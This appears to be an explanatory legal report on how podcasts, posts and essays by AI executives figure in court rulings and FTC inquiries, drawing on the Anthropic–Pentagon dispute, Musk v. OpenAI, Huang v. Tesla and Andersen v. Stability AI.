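# How informal statements by AI executives shape regulation, litigation and public trust

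## What counts as an informal statement, and the routes it can take

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published a long essay that argued, among other things, for firm limits on AI surveillance and AI weapons in democracies. The Pentagon later included the essay in the official record for its decision to exclude Anthropic as a security risk. Two courts discussed the essay in rulings that reached opposite outcomes. The first ruling was the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and the second was *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), from the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

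AI company leaders often speak in public, on social media and podcasts, in interviews and in essays on their own websites. Lawyers, regulators, legislators and journalists collect these statements and use them in ways the speaker may never have intended. In this report, an informal statement is anything a company leader says in public outside a formal filing, a contract or sworn testimony. Blog posts and press statements issued in the chief executive's name both count.

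Filings, contracts and testimony are not informal statements because each has built-in legal rules that give people a reason to be careful. A US company that wants to sell shares to the public files a registration statement, the S-1, and investors can sue over false statements in it. A contract gives the other side a legal right to what was promised. A witness who knowingly lies under oath risks prosecution. Podcasts have no comparable built-in rules, and although other laws can apply to a remark afterwards, the speaker may not be thinking about them at the time.

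The Anthropic dispute produced nearly every kind of statement. Amodei's essay, a February interview with the New York Times and a public statement later that month are all informal statements. The three months of emails in which he and a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, exchanged draft contract language do not count, and neither do the sworn declarations that both sides gave the court or a memo that Amodei sent to his staff. The memo reached the press the day after the Pentagon had finalised its decision. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, found no sign that officials had known of it when they decided, so it is very unlikely to have influenced them.

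Diaries, texts and emails are a different kind of evidence, useful here only for comparison. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI brought out a good deal of it, including a diary that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had to discuss in the case. Axios' *Musk-OpenAI case shows chatbot evidence risk* quotes a lawyer, James Rubinowitz, who calls the diary striking "precisely because it is rare" and expects chatbot logs to become routine as equivalent evidence in suits against executives within a decade. A diarist has no audience to impress, so a diary is a fairly good guide to what its writer believed, but customers and investors can't have relied on one they hadn't read. Many people may have acted on a public remark, though it is often hard to know whether the speaker believed it.

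### Six kinds of remark

How a remark can be used depends on the kind of claim it makes. A statement of fact about a product is the easiest to use, because it was either true or false when it was made. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has explained that the company's training gives Claude, its AI model, an "identity, character, values, and personality". The D.C. Circuit repeated those words in its opinion when describing how Claude works, much as it might have used a manual.

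A promise concerns what the company will do or refuse to do. On 26 February 2026, for example, Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access to Claude that it wanted. Breaking a promise does not make it a lie. Someone who sues over a broken promise normally has to show that the speaker never meant to keep it or that it was part of a bargain.

Predictions raise a similar problem, because a forecast can be honest but wrong. They can also hurt the speaker in ways that have little to do with accuracy. In spring 2026 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend its exclusion while the case was pending, saying that contract cancellations might cost it hundreds of millions of dollars or more. In their April order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges cited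 Amodei's public statement that the "vast majority" of customers would be "unaffected". He had presumably meant to reassure customers, but his statement also bore on how much harm Anthropic could claim in court.

A prediction can work as an admission, meaning a statement that helps the other side. Executives also make admissions deliberately. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has pointed out that conversations with a chatbot often lack the legal protection that covers talks with a lawyer or a therapist, as Axios notes. A user whose chats had surfaced in court might well quote this awkward concession about his company's own product. US evidence rules generally let a litigant use an opponent's own words despite the ban on hearsay, so lawyers look for remarks like this.

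Opinions are harder to use. Amodei's call in his essay for "bright red lines" around certain military and surveillance uses of AI can't be proved true or false, and the First Amendment protects it. Jokes are worse still, because their tone is lost in a transcript. If a founder posts that the new model "has already asked for a raise", followers will get the joke, but two years later an opposing lawyer may offer the line as evidence that the founder thought the system had wishes of its own.

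A regulator has to sort remarks in this way before acting on them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, defines a deceptive practice in its overview of its powers (2025) as a material representation, omission or practice "likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances". A false claim about what a product does easily meets this definition. The founder's joke does not, because a reasonable consumer would not believe it. Vague praise ("the most thoughtful AI ever made"), which lawyers call puffery, usually does not meet it either.

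How to classify a statement is often open to dispute, because one sentence can belong to two types. Amodei's announcement of 26 February criticized the government's position, and Judge Lin treated it as criticism. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit, called it a "final, public refusal" to accept a contract term. The two rulings differ partly because the judges described the announcement differently.

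### How a lawsuit runs

A federal civil case begins with a complaint. U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* describes a complaint as the document in which the plaintiff describes an injury, explains how the defendant caused it and asks the court for a remedy, which may be money or an order to stop the harmful conduct. Informal remarks enter a case most easily at this stage, because a lawyer can quote any podcast in the complaint before a judge has weighed the quotation.

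The defendant generally has 21 days to answer, but can first file a motion to dismiss, often arguing that the complaint, even if accurate, describes no legal wrong. To decide that question, the judge assumes the alleged facts are true. It is easy to read too much into headlines about these rulings. When a judge at this stage repeats an executive's remark and lets the case proceed, the ruling means only that the remark could matter if the plaintiff's account holds up.

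The next stage is discovery, in which the two sides must give each other documents and name their witnesses. It can include depositions, in which a lawyer questions a witness under oath while a court reporter records every word. The lawyer can read an executive's old post aloud and ask him what it meant, whether he believed it and what the company's engineers had told him that week. His answers become testimony, even though the post was informal. Diaries and emails usually surface at this stage too.

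Either side may then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on the ground that the key facts are undisputed. The judge reads the evidence in the light most favourable to the side resisting the motion, but that side still needs enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find in its favour. A "scintilla", the Supreme Court's term, which Judge Lin quoted, is not enough. A claim based on a single ambiguous post could therefore survive a motion to dismiss but fail at summary judgment if discovery produced no other evidence to support it.

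If the case isn't dismissed or settled, it goes to trial, where the judge decides which evidence the jury may hear. The jury has six to twelve people and must normally be unanimous. The plaintiff has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, a much lower standard than in a criminal trial. Some laws allow punitive damages on top of compensation, to punish the defendant and warn others. According to the U.S. Courts guide for journalists, the "overwhelming majority" of civil cases end before trial, through a judge's ruling or a settlement.

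In a suit against a government agency, by contrast, the court works mainly from the administrative record, the file the agency compiles to justify its decision. An executive's essay may therefore be in evidence because an official put it there. Anthropic had to bring two such suits because, as Lawfare explains, the Pentagon had acted under two different statutes. One statute sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit, with no trial court or jury. In California, Judge Lin also considered sworn declarations from outside the record, because courts there allow more evidence when a claim rests on the Constitution.

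### How an agency inquiry runs

An agency can open an inquiry without waiting for an injured person to sue. At the FTC, the usual first formal step in a consumer-protection matter is a civil investigative demand, which the press often calls a subpoena. It can require documents, physical objects, written answers and oral testimony. The recipient must certify under oath that it has produced everything the demand covers. A company that objects can petition the commissioners to narrow or cancel the demand, and if it refuses to comply, the agency can ask a court to enforce it. The FTC says in its guide for businesses that a recipient is not necessarily a suspect, since the agency also sends demands to people who may only have relevant information. In the same guide, it warns that a court sanctioned Amazon in part for wrongly withholding documents covered by one of these demands.

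Once the agency has its documents and testimony, the commissioners can act if they have "reason to believe" that someone has broken the law. They may issue a complaint, which goes before an administrative judge, or go straight to a federal court for an injunction. Many companies prefer to settle, and the rules let them sign a consent order without admitting liability. The inquiry can also end without any of these steps. JD Supra's *The Art of Responding to an FTC CID*, written for companies that receive these demands, calls the demand "only the first step" and notes that a good response may close the matter with no further action.

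*US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported one such inquiry on 30 September 2026, a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House. By mid-October the FTC had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency sought testimony from Anthropic's executives on 26 October, the same day the company was pitching its share offering. The inquiry reportedly concerns a series of safety incidents, and nothing suggests that an executive's remark prompted it. But the agency's lawyers could use testimony to question executives about their own informal remarks.

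Legislatures and public opinion have no such stages. A senator can read a chief executive's post aloud at a hearing without anyone first checking whether it is accurate or in context, and a voter can stop believing a company for any reason.

### Quoted, relied on, decisive

A remark can appear in an official document without having mattered, so it helps to distinguish three levels of effect. A remark is quoted if it appears in the document, relied on if a decision-maker gives it as a reason, and decisive if the outcome would probably have been different without it.

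In the April order on Anthropic's request for a suspension, the judges quoted Amodei's line about unaffected customers and relied on it, since it bore on the harm they were weighing. But it was probably not decisive. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing during an active conflict. They would have had to consider that conflict even if Amodei had said nothing.

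Calling a remark decisive means claiming that the decision would have been different if the executive had kept quiet. Courts test that claim in retaliation cases, where someone accuses the government of punishing protected speech. Under the test Judge Lin applied, the speaker must first show that the speech was a substantial motivating factor. The government must then prove that it would have made the same decision anyway, not just that it could have. She held that the government had failed to prove this. The D.C. Circuit majority, which placed the burden of proving causation on Anthropic, found no causal link. Judge Katsas reasoned that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after the January essay and acted only when the talks collapsed (passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals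 court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November.

Judges with a written record and months of argument can disagree about whether a remark was decisive, so an outsider should be slow to say that one was. In most proceedings, nobody asks that question. A judge can list five reasons for a ruling without saying which were necessary. Outsiders can only infer a remark's influence from the reasons given, the timing, and similar cases in which the executive had said nothing.

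### The remarks nobody collects

The remarks that people can study are mostly the ones that caused trouble. Executives produce thousands of hours of talk, nearly all of it without legal consequence, and nobody keeps a list of the interviews that led to nothing. Judge Katsas gave an incidental example when he observed that Anthropic had advocated limits on AI since its founding, and that the Pentagon had never acted against it through 2024 and 2025, a period that included a $200 million contract. A collection of court cases would contain none of those two years of public argument. Anyone who used only the cases to estimate the risk of speaking would therefore put it far too high, and there is no sound way to correct the estimate because nobody knows the total number of remarks.

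The bias also runs the other way, because some effects stay hidden. FTC investigations are generally non-public before a complaint, so an inquiry that began with a careless interview and closed without a complaint may leave no public trace. Journalists have no right to attend depositions, and the material that parties exchange in discovery does not become part of the trial record. U.S. Courts warns that a settlement's terms, amount and some of the evidence may remain unavailable, and that often even the fact of a settlement is not on the public record. An embarrassing podcast clip could have added millions to a settlement without the public knowing.

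## How courts admit, test and discount an executive's words

Federal courts usually admit the few remarks that reach them, because American evidence law makes it easy for lawyers to use the other side's own words. The harder disputes are about what those words prove. Four of the Federal Rules of Evidence matter most, and an invented example shows how they work together.

Suppose the chief executive of an AI company tells a podcast host in March, "Our assistant can't leak your files. We fixed that last year." When the host looks doubtful, the executive adds that nothing is impossible and that his engineers still see a handful of leaks a month. Later in the interview he calls customers who complain about privacy "professional victims". In June the assistant sends a small law firm's client files to a stranger, and the firm sues the company.

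### One podcast remark under four rules

The first obstacle is hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom that a lawyer offers to prove the truth of what it asserts. Judges normally exclude hearsay because nobody could cross-examine the speaker when he spoke. Rule 801(d)(2) removes an opposing party's own statements from the definition. Because the party here is a company, the law firm relies on the part of the rule about agents and employees. It covers statements about matters within the scope of the speaker's job, made while he held that job. A chief executive talking about his product's security clearly qualifies. If he had retired in February, the firm would need another route, and it might have one if the company had reposted the clip with approval, because the rule also covers statements a party has adopted as its own.

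The remark doesn't have to have seemed damaging when the executive made it, and he doesn't need first-hand knowledge of what he described. A chief executive who repeats what his engineers told him can bind the company even if they were wrong. The rule lets the law firm play the podcast against the company, but the company generally can't play its chief executive's reassuring interviews to prove that its product was safe. It would have to call him, or someone who knows, to testify.

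Some uses of a remark avoid the hearsay problem. If the firm offers the line about a handful of cases a month to show that the company knew of leaks, the jury doesn't have to accept the number as accurate, because the firm is using the line only to show what the executive had in mind in March.

Next, the firm has to authenticate the recording under Rule 901 by producing enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the firm says it is. This is a low bar. The host can testify that she recorded the conversation, someone who knows the executive's voice can identify it, or the firm can point to the copy on the company's own channel. The company may still try to persuade the jury that the recording is fake.

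Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as proof. Nearly all useful evidence harms one side, so harm alone doesn't justify exclusion. A judge would almost certainly allow the claim about leaks under this rule, but would probably exclude the line about professional victims because it proves little about whether the files were secure and could lead jurors to punish the speaker for being rude.

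Finally, the firm would like to play only the two confident sentences. Under Rule 106, the company can insist that the jury hear, at the same time, any other part of the conversation that fairness requires. A 2023 amendment allows this even if the hearsay rule would otherwise exclude that part, and extends Rule 106 to unrecorded speech. If the company insisted, the jury would hear the executive retreat from his boast right after he made it. That would make the boast look less like a lie, but it would also show the jury that he knew about the monthly leaks, so the company's lawyers might prefer to leave the clip short.

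### The deepfake argument

In *Huang v. Tesla*, Tesla tried a bolder answer to recorded statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk. Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died in 2018 when his Tesla hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, while its Autopilot driver-assistance system was on. His family sued in state court and wanted to question Musk under oath about his recorded statements on Autopilot, including a claim at a 2016 conference that Tesla's cars could already drive themselves more safely than a person could.

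Tesla's lawyers replied in 2023 that they couldn't vouch for the recordings because Musk was the subject of many deepfakes. They also resisted his deposition. Courts often shield top executives from questioning under the apex doctrine, considering whether the executive has unique personal knowledge and whether the other side has tried less intrusive sources first. Without such a limit, anyone suing a large company could pressure it to settle by threatening to take up its chief executive's time.

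Judge Evette Pennypacker called the authenticity argument "deeply troubling" in a tentative ruling that April. On Tesla's reasoning, she wrote, famous people could say whatever they liked in public and then "hide behind the potential for their recorded statements being a deep fake". She tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions for up to three hours, including whether he had made the statements. That addressed both of Tesla's objections, since Tesla had opposed questioning the person best placed to say whether the recordings were real. Tesla settled with the family in April 2024, just before trial, so no jury considered the recordings.

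The ruling came from a California trial court applying state rules, and it doesn't bind federal judges. Federal Rule 901 would probably have produced the same result, because merely suggesting that fakes exist is not evidence that a particular recording is fake. The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules has considered going further. Under a draft it was holding in reserve in 2025, a party alleging an AI fabrication would first have to produce evidence of it. If it did, the other side would have to show that the recording was more likely than not genuine. Such a rule would allow a party to expose a real fake without letting executives disown genuine interviews just by suggesting they could be fake.

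### Puffery, opinion and context

The evidence rules hardly matter when a lawsuit begins, because the judge at that stage assumes that the alleged facts are true. Public remarks are especially useful in a fraud complaint. Federal procedure requires a plaintiff alleging fraud to give particulars, usually who said what, when and where, and a podcast has a known speaker and date. Quoting selectively is risky, though, because if a complaint relies heavily on a post, the defendant can usually show the judge the full text.

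The most common defence of a boastful remark is that it was puffery. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered this defence in *Southland Sod Farms v. Stover Seed*, a 1997 dispute between sellers of grass seed. It held that the slogan "Less is More" was puffery, but that a claim that the grass needed 50 percent less mowing was not, because a buyer could measure it. By the same logic, an AI executive can call a model the most trustworthy in the world with little risk, but a court can check the claim that "it fails one time in ten thousand". Companies also use a version of this defence against investors.

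Puffery is a defense against the accusation that a speaker misled someone who relied on the words. It does little to stop a lawyer from using the same words to show what the speaker knew. A founder's complaint that a partner had "lost its way" is too vague to sue over, but it may still be good evidence that the founder was unhappy on the day he posted it.

Calling a remark an opinion is a similar defence with a similar weakness, because an opinion can imply facts. In 2018 Musk called Vernon Unsworth, a British caver who had helped rescue a group of Thai boys, "pedo guy" on Twitter. Unsworth sued for defamation, and Musk's lawyers argued that readers would take the phrase as an insult, not an accusation. The judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground, but in December 2019 a jury found for Musk in under an hour. A defence based on tone can work, but a defendant may have to go to trial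 to use it.

A lawyer can also use an old post to challenge a witness whose testimony contradicts it, by reading the post aloud and asking the witness to explain the difference. If the witness is the opposing party, the jury may use the post both to doubt the testimony and as proof of what the post asserted. For other witnesses, at the time of Musk's trial against OpenAI in 2026, an earlier remark that was not under oath could generally show only the inconsistency. Unusually, Musk had brought that suit himself, and his own public words did the most visible damage of any executive's.

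### How *Musk v. OpenAI* reached a jury

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. He sued in state court in February 2024, moved to federal court that August and added Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, as a defendant in November. He mainly claimed that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had breached a charitable trust, a duty to use donations for the donor's charitable purpose. He also claimed that they had unjustly enriched themselves and that Microsoft had helped with the breach. If he had won, the defendants might have had to pay OpenAI's nonprofit up to $150 billion, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). He also wanted Altman and Brockman removed.

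Private messages were central to Musk's case against OpenAI in its first two years, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had to assess similar material under a different standard each time. In March 2025 she refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case ran, because Musk had not shown that he would probably win. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that she found the founders' emails about their motives "highly suggestive" but insufficient. She wrote that it was a "toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed, and some evidence implied that Musk himself had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company.

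Two months later, on a motion to dismiss, Musk faced an easier test. He argued that emails from 2015 to 2019 formed an express contract. The judge disagreed and dismissed that claim, but she let him proceed on an *implied* contract, which a court infers from how people behaved, according to her ruling in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Elon Musk's Case Against OpenAI Can Go Forward, as to Some Claims* (2025).

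By October 2025 the parties had exchanged documents, and OpenAI (2025) moved for summary judgment. It argued that Musk had no right to enforce a charitable trust, that no such trust existed and that one of his fraud claims was filed too late. In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial, drawing on two documents from the autumn of 2017, when the founders were arguing about OpenAI's structure.

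One was a September email from Shivon Zilis, who often carried messages between Musk and the other founders. She told Musk that Brockman would "like to continue with the non-profit structure". The other was a note that Brockman wrote to himself two months later. He wrote that he couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit, and that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp, or benefit corporation, is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.) Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quotes Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, as saying that the ruling confirmed "substantial evidence" of knowingly false assurances. He slightly overstated the ruling, since the judge had decided only that a jury could reasonably side with Musk.

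The pair of documents mattered because lawyers alleging a broken promise struggle to prove that the speaker never meant to keep it. People rarely write that down, but Brockman had written something close to it in a journal that also included the line "Making the money for us sounds great and all", as The Republic reported. Because Brockman was a defendant, Rule 801(d)(2) let Musk use his words against him. OpenAI could reply that the note showed Brockman worrying about whether a statement would be honest, which most liars don't do. Both readings are reasonable, and it is up to a jury to choose between them.

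The defendants also argued that the whole suit was filed too late. The statute of limitations for breach of a charitable trust was three years, and that period can start when the plaintiff knew, or should have known, of the wrong. The Daily Journal explained that Gonzalez Rogers refused to end the case on this ground because Musk had offered a different timeline. He said the breach wasn't complete, or at least that he hadn't known of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 led OpenAI to drop its limits on investors' profits. There was therefore a factual dispute about when he knew.

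### The post of 24 September 2020

Jury selection began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Shortly before, the judge had split the case into liability and remedies phases and limited the jury to an advisory role, according to the Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*. She would make the decision herself, although she had indicated that she would very probably follow the nine jurors' view.

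The judge also kept out a subject that leaders on both sides often discuss in public, telling the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (Fortune, 2026). She barred Musk's expert, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, from telling the jury how likely he thought an AI catastrophe was. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, protested that she had barred only numerical estimates and that the risk was real. She called it ironic that his client was "developing the same technology". Musk still brought up killer robots on the stand until she told him that the jurors had got the point, SFist reported. Years of interviews about extinction would have given the jury very little evidence of whether Musk had attached conditions to his donations, and they might have badly distracted the jurors, which Rule 403 is meant to prevent.

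Under questioning from his own lawyer, Musk described losing faith in OpenAI in three phases. According to Michigan Public (2026), he was at first "enthusiastically supportive", then "a little uncertain", and finally convinced that "they were looting the nonprofit". He said the final phase began around 2022. The account was plausible, since people often come to distrust a partner gradually. It also put his discovery of the wrong within the time limit for suing, so the defence tried to show that he had discovered it earlier.

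William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, relied mainly on private papers. He showed Musk a 2018 email with a term sheet, which summarized the proposed terms for investing in a for-profit arm that aimed to raise $10 billion. Musk said he hadn't read the fine print. "It's a four-page document," Savitt answered. Savitt also confronted him with earlier testimony that outside investment was consistent with OpenAI's nonprofit status as long as investors' profits were capped. He then asked about a 2020 conversation in which, according to Lopatto and Robertson's (2026) account from the courtroom, Musk had told Altman that the Microsoft deal made OpenAI look "hypocritical" and that it should "at least change the name".

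Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, needed to show only that Musk had known of his claim against Microsoft, or should have known, before 14 November 2021. That would make the claim too late, because Musk had not sued Microsoft until November 2024. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, Cohen first got Musk to acknowledge earlier testimony that he was "literal" and "said what he meant", then put a Twitter thread on the screen.

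OpenAI announced on 22 September 2020 that Microsoft would get an exclusive licence to GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT. One user tagged Musk and complained that OpenAI was supposed to spread the technology, and another suggested the name ClosedAI. Two days after the announcement, Musk wrote that the news seemed like "the opposite of open" and that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft". Cohen asked Musk whether he had understood this at the time. Musk said that he had meant what he wrote, but that Altman had later reassured him that OpenAI was still on mission. Cohen confirmed the date and ended his questioning.

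The order of Cohen's questions was clever. Musk first agreed that he meant what he said, which made it hard to then explain away "captured" as Twitter exaggeration, much as he had done with his insult to Unsworth. The post also raised no hearsay problem, because Musk was the opposing party. In any case, Microsoft wanted only to show the jury that Musk believed in 2020 that Microsoft had captured OpenAI. It wasn't trying to prove the claim itself, which it firmly rejected.

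Molo gave part of a decent answer to the post in his closing argument. He separated Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 deals with OpenAI, which Musk had accepted because they capped investors' returns, from the much larger deal whose terms Musk learned in late 2022. The thread supports this account, since the users were complaining about an exclusive licence and nobody accused anyone of looting a charity. Someone can dislike a partner's influence without thinking he has grounds to sue. According to Courthouse News' *Rhetoric, accusations pepper close of Musk-Altman courtroom slugfest*, Molo also had a text in which Musk called the later investment "a bait and switch", which is much closer than the post to the claim he eventually brought. But the reassurance that Musk said he received was private, between him and Altman, and by then both men's honesty was under attack. Former colleagues, including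 Mira Murati, once OpenAI's chief technology officer, had called Altman untruthful. Savitt told the jury that witnesses had failed to recall something 150 to 200 times, mostly on Musk's side.

*OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Musk's lawyers failed to object to a document during his cross-examination, which opened the door to questions about his $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI in 2025. The rules of evidence protect a party only if its lawyer objects in time. The defence used the bid to suggest that Musk had been willing to run OpenAI's assets for profit himself.

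### What the jury decided, and the appeal

Cohen ended by telling the jurors to "just remember the tweet," according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*. They began deliberating on the morning of 18 May and took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding at once and dismissed the claims. The Ringer (2026) reported that the verdict form, which both sides had agreed to, put the questions about the time limit first. A copy of the form published by The Decoder (2026) shows that the jurors answered only those questions, so they never decided whether anyone had stolen a charity.

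Musk's post hurt him, though how much is less clear. Microsoft used it to show what he knew and when, and he lost on that question. Microsoft's lawyers give the post a great deal of credit. Jay Jurata, Cohen's colleague, told The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026) that "Just remember the tweet" was "your whole statute-of-limitations case in four words". But lawyers explaining their own win are not neutral, and jurors don't give reasons. The jury quite likely relied on the post, at least in the claim against Microsoft, where Cohen had asked for little else.

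It is harder to argue that the post was decisive. Musk would also have lost if the jury thought that he *should* have known in time, and the licence, OpenAI's creation of a for-profit arm in 2019 and Microsoft's first $1 billion investment that year were all public. On the claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, the jury also had the term sheet, the 2020 conversation and evidence that Musk had himself pushed for a for-profit company under his control. Sarah Eddy, who argued for OpenAI alongside Savitt, told The American Lawyer that the case on lateness largely overlapped with the case on the merits. Without the post, OpenAI would probably still have won, and Microsoft might have too.

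Musk promised an appeal to the Ninth Circuit the same day and complained on X that he had lost on a "calendar technicality". In another post, later deleted, he called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge". Neither post will help him much, because an appeals court works from the trial record. The judge had already told the courtroom that there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding. She suggested that an appeal would be difficult because lateness was a question of fact, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. Appeals judges don't hear the witnesses again, and they normally overturn factual findings only when they are clearly wrong. Musk would have a better chance with a legal error, perhaps in what the judge told the jury about when the clock starts, though it doesn't help him that both sides agreed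 to the verdict form.

Musk also needed permission to appeal early, because a losing party can usually appeal only when the whole case is over. He and his AI company, xAI, still had antitrust claims against OpenAI, and OpenAI had counterclaims against them. Savitt said on 22 May that Musk had asked the judge for permission and that OpenAI had opposed the request. Four days later, Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that Musk's team was preparing both an appeal and a possible second phase in the trial court.

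### Public posts and private papers

Most of what people remember from the trial was private. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) described hundreds of pieces of evidence, including diary entries and embarrassing texts, and The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* called Brockman's note the most damaging item for OpenAI. The note mattered in January, when it helped Musk reach a jury. It had no visible effect on the result in May, because the jurors stopped before they reached the question it addressed. Nobody knows what they would have made of it, so the verdict does not show that a private journal matters less than a tweet.

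Private and public statements are useful for proving different things. Musk needed to show that other people had been insincere, and almost nothing they had said in public could have shown that, so he needed a lawsuit to get their private words. Microsoft had the easier task of showing that Musk held a belief by a certain date. His post was ideal for this because it was short, public and dated, and he couldn't plausibly deny writing it. Microsoft could have found it before the lawsuit began.

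OpenAI proved a similar point with private papers, but this was harder. A term sheet shows what someone received, but Musk could say he hadn't read it properly, which he couldn't say about his own post. That is probably why the post was better evidence of timing, even though it was weaker evidence of what had happened at OpenAI. An executive's public complaint about a partner records what he knew and when, even if he was thinking only of his followers, and years later that date can decide whether he is allowed to sue.

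## Copyright, voice and trade-secret disputes: remarks as proof of knowledge

Musk's old post hurt him because the jury had to decide what he knew and when. In intellectual property cases, too, the plaintiff often wants to show what a company knew about its own conduct. AI executives have talked freely about how they gather training data, and copyright owners have collected their remarks.

### What a remark can help prove

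To win an ordinary copyright claim, called direct infringement, an owner must show a valid copyright and copying of protected parts of the work. The defendant's state of mind doesn't matter, so a company can infringe by accident. A remark therefore helps prove direct infringement only if it describes the copying. If a chief executive tells a podcast host, "We trained on every photo we could find," a photographer who hasn't seen any of the company's data can plausibly allege that her photos were among them.

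State of mind matters more when somebody else does the copying. An AI company may argue that its users made the infringing pictures by typing the prompts, so the copyright owner has to rely on secondary liability. One form is inducement, which the Supreme Court set out in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), a case about file-sharing software. A company is liable if it distributes a product to promote infringement and shows that aim by "clear expression or other affirmative steps". Selling a product that has substantial lawful uses, such as a video recorder, isn't enough, even if the seller knows that some customers will misuse it. Companies rarely announce that they want customers to infringe, so an executive's careless remark in an interview can be valuable evidence of intent.

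The Supreme Court made secondary liability harder to prove in March 2026. Techdirt's *With Cox V. Sony The Supreme Court Provides Yet Another Internet-Protecting Decision* (2026) explains that the case, *Cox v. Sony*, was a broadband provider's challenge to a finding that it was liable for its customers' file-sharing. Law360's *The Biggest Copyright Rulings Of 2026* (2026) lists the decision, which limited internet providers' liability, among the year's most important. Lawyers are still arguing about how far it reaches, but a remark showing only that a leader knew about infringement is probably weaker evidence now than one recommending it.

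Knowledge also affects how much a defendant pays. An owner who registered the work in time can ask for statutory damages instead of proving an actual loss. For ordinary infringement, US law sets these at $750 to $30,000 per work, however many copies were made. PPC Land's *Court finds fair use in AI training but rejects piracy defense* notes that the maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Wilful roughly means that the defendant knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the risk.

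Suppose an AI company copies 2,000 registered photographs and has no valid defence. A jury must award at least $1.5 million and can normally award up to $60 million. Now suppose the founder once told an interviewer, "We knew the photographers would say no, so we didn't ask." If that remark persuades the jury that the company acted wilfully, the maximum rises to $300 million. The minimum stays at $1.5 million, so the jury could still award $5,000 per photograph, or $10 million. The remark might therefore change the verdict very little but still add a lot to a settlement, because the company would risk paying up to $240 million more at trial.

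### Mostaque's two-gigabyte file

A group of artists sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, in January 2023. They also sued Midjourney, which runs a rival generator, and the art site DeviantArt, and later added Runway, which they say helped train Stable Diffusion. In October 2023 Judge William Orrick dismissed everything in their first complaint except the claim that Stability had copied images for training. The artists had argued that Stable Diffusion contained "compressed copies" of their pictures, and he told them to define the phrase and give plausible facts to support it.

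Emad Mostaque, then Stability's chief executive, had already said that the makers of Stable Diffusion "compressed" 100,000 gigabytes of pictures into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" any of them. This was very close to what the artists needed, and they included it in their new complaint. Judge Orrick quoted it in his August 2024 ruling in *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

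Stability objected that one "isolated" word from its chief executive couldn't show that it meant to promote infringement, especially as people can use Stable Diffusion to make pictures that resemble nobody's work. Orrick let the inducement claim proceed. He distinguished the case from the one about video recorders because the artists alleged that Stable Diffusion was built largely on copyrighted works and necessarily drew on them when it ran. He found it plausible at that stage that Stability had created the product to facilitate infringement "by design". He cited as support Mostaque's comment and articles by academics and others reporting that image generators sometimes reproduce their training images.

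Orrick therefore relied on the remark, but it probably wasn't decisive. Runway complained that the artists had quoted Stability's executives but not its own. Orrick still let the inducement claim against Runway proceed, because the artists alleged that it had helped develop the model, distributed it through popular coding sites and sold products that included it. If that was enough against Runway, similar allegations would probably have been enough against Stability. The comparison is imperfect because the artists also used Mostaque's words against Runway as evidence of what the model contained. Runway will have a better objection at trial, because the rule that lets a litigant use an opponent's own words doesn't obviously cover statements by another company's chief executive.

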